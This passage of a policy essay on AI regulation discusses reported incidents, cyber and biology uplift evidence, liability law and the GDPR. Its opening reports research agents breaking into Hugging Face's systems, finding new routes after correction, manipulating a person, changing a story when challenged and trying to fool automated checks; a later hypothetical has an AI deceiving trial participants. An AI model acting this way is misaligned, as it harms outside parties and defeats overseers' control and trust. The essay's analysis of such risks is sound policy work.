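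Ordinary engineering would probably have helped a great deal. OpenAI had software that could read agents' reasoning and flag trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because engineers improved the software after learning what to look for. OpenAI also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the same instructions and controls as its customers' versions.

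The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, already forbids breaking into computers. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under it, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. But the student behind the worm released it on purpose, even if he did not mean it to do so much damage. The Act is mostly about intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, though civil lawsuits are a separate matter.

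This reading is weakest where it attributes the problem to one company, because AISI is a different organisation and most of the trouble there came from an Anthropic model. A stronger argument is that both incidents happened during hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. Those conditions are still narrow, and AISI has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

### How the two incidents compare with a loose wire

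Neither incident can be reproduced as reliably as a heater's overheating. If OpenAI ran the same tests again, different agents would find different routes, or perhaps none. But researchers can measure how often such failures occur. AISI ran one challenge many times and counted the bad runs, and OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems. Safety engineers already deal with intermittent faults, so in this respect these failures differ from ordinary defects only in degree.

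Both incidents spread beyond the product. The agents used other people's computers and accounts, and at AISI an agent tried to manipulate a real person. A recall could not have undone any of that. Computer worms also spread, but people write them for that purpose.

Whether the agents adapted depended on the type of correction. When OpenAI wiped the message board and closed the route to it, agents found another within days. At AISI, an agent changed its story when someone challenged it. Yet when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, they stayed out, although many had already stopped running for unknown reasons. These corrections all changed the agents' surroundings. Neither case involved the greater worry, that a model will learn to hide a fault when its developer tries to train the fault away. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to fool automated checks but only rare, weak signs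 of attempts to hide from people.

The incidents therefore differ clearly from an ordinary defect in one respect and partly in the other two. Ordinary product rules also would not have covered the main incident, because standards, recalls and most defect claims apply to products on the market, and nobody had sold the research model. Approval before release would not have covered it either, because OpenAI never planned to release the model. The closest comparison may be a leak from a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, where safety rules have to cover the work inside the laboratory. Someone who blames the incident entirely on poor supervision could still want similar rules for AI developers.

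### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful experiment would be to give a series of increasingly capable models the same tasks, with full safeguards and no impossible problems. If harmful behaviour stayed rare as the models improved, that would support the supervision interpretation. If it rose anyway, better supervision would look like a temporary fix. The AISI results come from a crude version of this experiment, but the seven models differed in too many ways to show whether ability was the cause.

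The number of agents would also matter. Suppose one unsupervised agent in 100 would attack an outside system, and safeguards made this 100 times less likely. A company running a million agents should still expect about 100 attacks. Monitoring might catch most of them, but nobody yet has a fully reliable way to watch so many agents at once.

Another experiment would train a model to stop when a task is impossible, as OpenAI says it is now doing, and then have outsiders test it in situations not covered in training. If the model still stopped, the fault would look much more like one that engineers can repair. If it behaved well only in familiar tests, it would have adapted to correction in the way that most worries supporters of stronger rules.

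Records from ordinary use would also help, since both major incidents took place in laboratories. METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents defy their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. A few years of these logs could show how often customers' agents do this and whether the rate changes with each new model. The public now learns of such cases mostly when a company chooses to disclose them or, as in July, when a victim does.

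## Evidence on misuse

A model can be misused without malfunctioning, as when someone asks for help with an attack and gets it. But criminals broke into computers, and a few groups tried to make biological weapons, long before language models existed. The relevant risk for AI rules is therefore marginal risk, the harm an AI system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

### A worked example

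Suppose 200 people a year try to sabotage a water company, and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, two succeed. A new AI model then raises the chance to 3%.

| | People who try | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| The same people use the model | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| The easier attack also attracts 800 others | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

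The marginal risk is four attacks a year in the second case and 28 in the third. Most of the difference comes from the number of people who try.

The answer also depends on what attackers could already use. If they could already download a model that gave them a 2.9% chance, the new one would add only about one attack a year among 1,000 people. Each developer in a series of such releases could fairly call the marginal risk of its own model tiny, even as the total risk kept rising.

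Experiments can measure how likely an attempt at misuse is to succeed, but not how many people will try. That number has to come from police, security firms and government agencies, which know only about the attacks that someone noticed.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, specifically for hacking. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

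Mythos Preview could also find and exploit software flaws for people who lacked the skills themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for a way to take over a program remotely, and by morning they had a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The improvement was sudden. An earlier model that Anthropic gave flaws in the Firefox browser produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

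Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time of the announcement, and Anthropic withheld their details, so outsiders could check very few of its examples.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI found that a later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done. However, these networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

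Some people still suspected hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. At exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence on finding them was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

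Attackers probably already had access to much of the ability to find flaws. The risk Mythos Preview added came more from its ability to turn a flaw into a working attack.

### The attacks British officials have seen

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, had better information than most about actual attacks. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

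Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security professionals had built it to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models that they bought from illegal resellers.

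The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would lack without them. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

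That is reassuring about the methods, but less so about the number of attacks. In the worked example, AI does most of its damage by increasing the number of attempts, which requires no new technique. An agent that tries the same old technique on 10,000 companies overnight will find the few that forgot to change a password.

However, AI-assisted attacks can rise without a rise in total attacks, because some of these criminals would have attacked without AI a year earlier and have only changed tools. An estimate of the risk that AI adds would have to exclude them, and the agency's finding does not.

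### A better-defended network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test, using a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

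The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. But the test was harder in that the network had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, which real intruders often exploit.

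The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This judgment is compatible with the agency's position a week earlier, although it may look like a reversal. In November the agency was describing attacks with tools that criminals already had, while the December test measured what the most capable models could do for an attacker who had them without safeguards.

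### Openly released models

How soon attackers get such models depends largely on open releases. AISI has estimated that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that held for hacking, models as good as Mythos Preview would have become freely available between August and December 2026. The rise that the NCSC reported began in September, which is consistent with open models contributing to it. But the timing is weak evidence, because some of the attackers used commercial models and the attack software was improving too. On the same estimate, a model that could beat AISI's December test might be free to download by the middle of 2027.

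A company that keeps a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and cut off customers. It loses all these controls once it releases the model's files, so a regulator that wants to prevent misuse of an open model has to act before its release, when there is the least evidence.

Even then, a national rule binds only developers under that country's jurisdiction. If the United States stopped American companies from releasing a dangerous model openly, a Chinese company could still release a similar one. The American rule would reduce the risk until that release, but would do little afterwards. If the rule covered only closed models, attackers could use open ones.

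The NCSC named both resale and open models as routes to misuse, but resale is easier to deal with because developers can control it. A law could require developers to know who their large customers are and to close accounts that resell access illegally, though this would not affect open models.

Open models also help defenders. A small software project can run one to check its own code without sending that code to another company or waiting for an invitation to a programme like Glasswing. A ban on open releases would take this option away from many of the people least able to pay for alternatives.

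### Whether defenders can keep up in cybersecurity

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, and the company's repair protects everyone who installs it. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they have since become a standard way to make software safer. Anthropic also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though perhaps not at first.

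Defenders could struggle in the short run. A software company may publish a repair within days, but a hospital may take months to install it on a scanner it is reluctant to switch off. The NCSC also warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target by mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its own defensive agent shuts down the wrong server. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on.

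So far, the evidence in cybersecurity mostly favours hardening targets. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw, and it works whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen account or no AI at all. Hardening targets could still mean more regulation. When a water company neglects its security, its customers suffer much of the harm, so a legislature might reasonably require companies that run essential services to have basic protections. Those rules would apply to the companies and would not delay any AI model.

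The case for regulating models here is mainly that it would give defenders time. Project Glasswing gave them a head start because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. A testing rule could make such head starts normal. The December test strengthens this case, since a network with better security than many real ones was still compromised. If open models reach that level of capability before defences improve, what the NCSC now considers good practice may no longer be enough.

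### A trial with 153 novices

Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so researchers rely on experiments. The largest one in a real laboratory took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

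The participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that use some of the same skills as making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. Its members also generally got further before they failed. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any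 single AI model.

The result surprised a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Relying on the models' excellent scores in written biology tests would have led to a similar mistake, which supports the view that such tests exaggerate the danger.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial provides no evidence about whether a novice could obtain supplies or set up a laboratory. They did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

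### Why the trial may already be out of date

The trial cannot show how much a model from late 2026 would help the same people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

One explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a technique that people acquire only through practice. If so, better written advice would help little. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Practice still matters, but wrong advice was part of the barrier in the trial, so this improvement is a more specific reason for caution.

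*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 57 novices did computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The experiment used several models about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so the large difference in results is probably due more to the type of task than to newer AI. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, the only task on which they checked.

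Earlier trials were mostly smaller, and their results were mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists two from 2024 that found no significant benefit from AI. The results of a 2025 laboratory pilot tended to favour the AI group, but it had only ten participants.

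### How developers classify biological risk

Developers have to choose safeguards for a model before anyone knows whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It did not apply them to Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day. In a controlled trial, participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without AI, compared with 1.7 times for Sonnet 4. Two months later, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability, also as a precaution. Both companies were deciding how much uncertainty to accept, and neither had shown that a novice could use its model to make a weapon.

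The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes an experiment on whether the company's new model, Beam, would help a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experiment was a small exercise on paper and produced no statistically significant results. Reflection is only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

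Reflection used the results to help judge Beam's marginal risk. This is a sensible way to assess a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is available. But as in the worked example, if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, many small increases in risk can pass without anyone comparing the newest model with no AI at all. A regulator could require both comparisons.

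### Why biology is harder to defend, and what to regulate

Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than repairing software, which a company can do on millions of machines overnight. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and billions of people then needed doses. AI may shorten the design stage, but Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that it helps researchers less with laboratory work. This slows both attackers and vaccine developers, but the developers have to protect everyone, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

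Protecting potential victims is therefore a weaker option in biology, though stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks early would help. Regulating the materials needed for an attack is more promising. Companies make DNA to order, and a law could require them to check orders for dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. This would work whether an attacker used a downloaded model or ChatGPT, and it wouldn't cost AI developers anything or delay their products.

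Screening has limits, because a supplier in a country that doesn't require it could undercut the rest. The biosecurity review also reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert in tests of evading these checks, so suppliers would have to keep improving them. Rules on inputs and rules on models support each other here, because testers who find that a new model is good at evading screening can warn suppliers before its release.

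Present evidence supports mandatory DNA screening more strongly than it supports general restrictions on AI models to reduce biological risk. The laboratory trial does not show that AI enables novices to make these weapons. It is also not good evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe, because the models it tested gave worse advice. Requiring tests for biological risk in the most capable models seems justified, particularly before an open release, because the developer cannot add a filter afterward.

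## Whether liability law would be enough

David Sacks and other opponents of AI-specific rules would let courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. Some people who worry about catastrophe also favour this. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that developers who expect to pay for the risks they create will reduce them without an official telling them how. He was replying to the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

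### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell named four things that determine whether suing after harm works better than regulating beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and administrative cost. He concluded that lawsuits should be the main control for typical accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules.

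Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier AI, which favours liability. A company that will have to pay for accidents can use what it knows to choose the cheapest effective precaution, even one that no official has heard of. Weil adds that regulators can compel companies to adopt established safety practices but are bad at making them look for better ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

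The advantage shrinks when the developer doesn't know about the problem either. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew about it. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to look for such problems, but also a reason not to write down its worries, because plaintiffs can demand the documents.

A party harmed by AI may choose not to sue. Hugging Face had an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided against going to court. He asked instead for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of what the agents had done. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September OpenAI was nevertheless facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks.

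Misuse is harder to trace. If a criminal locks a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn that the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. Courts could in theory correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if only one injurer in four pays, courts can restore the incentive to take care by making that one pay four times the harm. But someone has to estimate that fraction, and a company that could barely afford the original damages cannot pay four times as much.

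Administrative cost is the least important factor here. Shavell (2012) cites several estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. But he also shows that negligence law inherently saves on enforcement, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check people who never hurt anyone. The saving is large for driving, where there are millions of drivers to watch, but much smaller for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build.

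### A $50 billion company and a $1 trillion harm

Liability law works least well when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and the threat of being sued does not fully deter it. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and could cause $1 trillion of harm. It can lose only what it has, so liability gives it reason to take only a twentieth of the harm into account. It also gains nothing by reducing the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

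The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $1 trillion disaster, and a safety measure costing $400 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Expected yearly loss without the measure | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving |
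|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| The company, under strict liability | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| The company, under negligence | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |

The measure's benefit to society clearly exceeds its cost. Under strict liability the company would not buy it, because it would spend $400 million to save $250 million. Under negligence it would buy it, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. Shavell (1986) proves more generally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that inability to pay weakens the incentive to take care, but by less under negligence than under strict liability.

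This is awkward for Weil, who prefers strict liability, but he has a good reply. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts look at care too narrowly. After a road accident, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Similarly, it would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model. The bottom row of the table therefore holds only if a court knows that the safety measure exists and decides that a careful company would have bought it. Once the company has bought it, negligence law gives the company no reason to care about the remaining $5 billion a year of expected harm.

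The largest developers are worth well over $50 billion, and some belong to parent companies with other profitable businesses. That reduces the problem but does not remove it. Much of an AI company's market value rests on hopes of future profits, which would disappear after a disaster, just when victims needed the money. In his original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He designed his proposals to get around this limit.

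### Making developers buy insurance

Governments already require insurance or a minimum level of assets for some risky activities, such as driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking (Shavell 2005). If the company in the example had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, or $5 billion with the safety measure, so it would buy the measure. If it could not earn enough to cover the premium, it would stop building the model, which is the right result if the model's benefits to others are not much larger than its revenue.

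The effect of compulsory liability insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell imagines a nuclear utility with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the premium will not depend on training, and the utility may train them less than if its own $200 million were at stake. An AI insurer would therefore need staff who can test models and inspect how a laboratory supervises its agents, which are much the same skills a regulator needs. It would also have to set prices without a long record of past claims.

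No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim either. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities, and would bar a developer from deploying a model if it could find neither an insurer nor enough capital of its own. He concedes that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. In practice it would be close to pre-release approval, with an insurer making the decision.

Requiring companies to hold enough assets to cover the harm they might cause could also shut out small companies that would be willing to pay for the risk they create. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to hold millions in assets would exclude someone who could easily afford the $100,000. Companies could buy insurance instead, but if nobody will sell it, only the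 richest AI developers can continue, which is what critics of licensing fear.

### Punishing near misses

Weil's most original proposal is to make companies pay for catastrophes their AI systems could have caused but did not. Courts can award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and are meant to punish or deter. Weil would use them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

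He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives people into joining when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which, divided among the participants, would give each another $20 million. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe after the smaller accident, while it still had the money.

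American law is not set up for punitive damages like those in Weil's example, which are 200 times the actual loss. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in an AI case. A legislature could drop that requirement, but the Constitution would still limit the size of awards. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards much above a single-digit ratio to the actual loss would be constitutional, although it has also let courts consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused.

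Another difficulty is that the penalty depends on the 0.2% estimate. An expert who put the risk at 0.002% would reduce the penalty from $2 billion to $20 million, and AI researchers' estimates differ by at least that factor of 100. Weil answers that any safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after a system has failed, when more is known. This is a fair point, but a regulator can often act without settling on a number, while a jury needs one to set the penalty. People who put the risk at 0.002% and people who put it at 0.2% could agree that OpenAI should have switched on the software that read its agents' reasoning, because it was cheap.

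The scheme also needs many near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 for each catastrophe, penalties can account for damage up to 1,000 times the most a company could pay or insure, but with ten, only up to ten times that amount. For the $50 billion company in the example, the scheme would need at least 20 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster. Nobody knows the true ratio, and an AI system that could wait for a good opportunity to do serious harm might produce no near misses.

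Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees this is a real problem and suggests setting penalties according to how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. Heavy penalties for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them, so the scheme would probably need a legal duty to report incidents.

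### The nuclear bargain

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model. Congress passed it in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations if a single accident could ruin them. Operators must carry insurance, but the law caps what they can owe. After a serious accident, the operator's own insurance pays first, and then every reactor operator in the country contributes to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that.

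The Act helps victims collect money quickly, but it is a much weaker deterrent, since $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the harm in the example. Weil rejects it for this reason. He argues that a cap makes sense if regulators already know how to make the technology safe and liability exists mainly to compensate people. Regulators do know how to make reactors safe, although in his view their rules also almost entirely stifled nuclear power. They don't know how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to worry about the worst cases.

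The shared pool may still be worth copying. A developer that had to help pay for a rival's disaster would have good reason to complain about the rival's safety practices, and it would understand those practices better than most officials would. But there are so few frontier developers that one disaster might bankrupt several of them.

### American courts

Under current US law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence or a defective product. Weil thinks that if a criminal got around a model's safeguards and used the model to run a huge scam, a developer that had done all the standard safety work would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

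The best-known suits so far concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide. Both cases had an identifiable victim and a written record of what the chatbot told him, which makes them much easier to bring than a suit over an anonymous cyberattack.

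The suit over OpenAI's agents raises a newer problem, because nobody told the agents to attack anyone. According to Kovacs, Anthropic has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. American courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to add frontier AI to the list. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) likewise argues that some of the risk to digital infrastructure will remain however careful developers are, and that this old doctrine is ready to use.

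Support for strict liability grew after the Hugging Face attack. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) warns that it might not work and could discourage the open release of models. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that has to pay for mistakes a law firm makes with its model might prefer to sell legal advice itself.

Weil thinks strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That would be true if courts were accurate and developers received all the benefits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009) that when courts make mistakes, safety standards can leave society better off by making litigation more predictable. So liability does not necessarily hinder innovation less than regulation does.

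### Europe's two directives

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985 and updated it in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a product defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That should help people suing over systems nobody fully understands.

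But the directive has large gaps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. Like other product rules, it also doesn't cover unreleased models.

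A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over harm from AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive the idea. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new act to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets rules for companies and lets officials fine them. It does not compensate a business attacked by an escaped agent, a gap that several members of parliament describe in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,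 2026).

### Harms within reach of a lawsuit

Liability can deal with harm that is small enough to pay for and that victims can trace to a solvent company. That includes harm from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, an agent that deletes a customer's files, and probably the Hugging Face attack, now that OpenAI has admitted it. In these cases, lawsuits may well work better than detailed rules, provided the law covers models still in testing and developers have to keep records of what their agents did. Shavell found in a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that combining liability with regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

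For some harms, victims have nobody they can successfully sue. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) says, however, that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner. An agent running on stolen accounts could be an example. A foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize, and governments can usually claim immunity. Weil also describes cases where the link between an action and the harm is too indirect for a court to impose liability. If Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out an unsafe product to stay ahead, nobody could plausibly sue Meta. He thinks this may justify direct regulation of open releases.

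Liability law has the most trouble with the worst catastrophes. A company that helps cause an engineered pandemic will go bankrupt long before it has paid the victims, and the courts may not be working. Punitive damages could address some of this risk in advance if smaller accidents that warn of it are common and juries can put a dollar value on the risk. If such accidents are rare, Weil himself says that governments may need to consider requiring approval for AI models, as the FDA does for drugs.

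## What the EU's data protection law did to innovation

Opponents of new AI rules often cite the GDPR as a warning, and economists have tried to measure its effect on innovation. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) reviews their work. Martin and von Grafenstein, a political scientist and a legal scholar, expected modest effects at most and had planned to call the review "Much Ado about Little?". But they concluded that the law was doing significant harm to innovation in Europe, though they found serious flaws in several of the more widely discussed studies.

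### What the law requires

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, an email address or a computer's internet address. It applies to organisations in the EU and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there.

An organisation must have a legal ground for each use of personal data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest". It must say in advance what the data is for, collect no more than that purpose requires, and keep the data secure. People can demand to see their data, have it corrected or erased, or take it to another company. Organisations must also assess risky uses beforehand, report data breaches and keep records to show they comply. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

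Suppose a start-up sells an app that records where people run. The company can use the routes to show customers their times, because that is what they signed up for. If it later wants to use the same routes to train a program that predicts knee injuries, it has to work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It may need to ask every customer for permission, and some will refuse or never answer. The law may make the project too slow or uncertain to be worth starting, even without forbidding it.

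Few of these rules were wholly new, because the EU had adopted a data protection directive in 1995, but the fines were far larger. The GDPR mostly sets out principles and leaves firms to decide how to apply them in each case. This lets the law cover technologies that nobody had thought of in 2016, but a cautious lawyer may treat a vague principle as a ban.

The law could hinder innovation by reducing the data available, using up money and staff time, and deterring investors. Large firms may cope better because they have lawyers and already hold data about their own customers. The law could also help innovation, because firms need new software to comply, people may be more willing to try products they trust, and the right to move data could help new companies win customers from established ones.

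### How researchers try to isolate the law's effect

Innovation in Europe changed for many reasons after the data protection law took effect in May 2018, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the law's effect. Most studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Europe with the change in a place where the law did not apply. For example, researchers might count investments in start-ups in both places.

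| | Deals a month before the law | Deals a month after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
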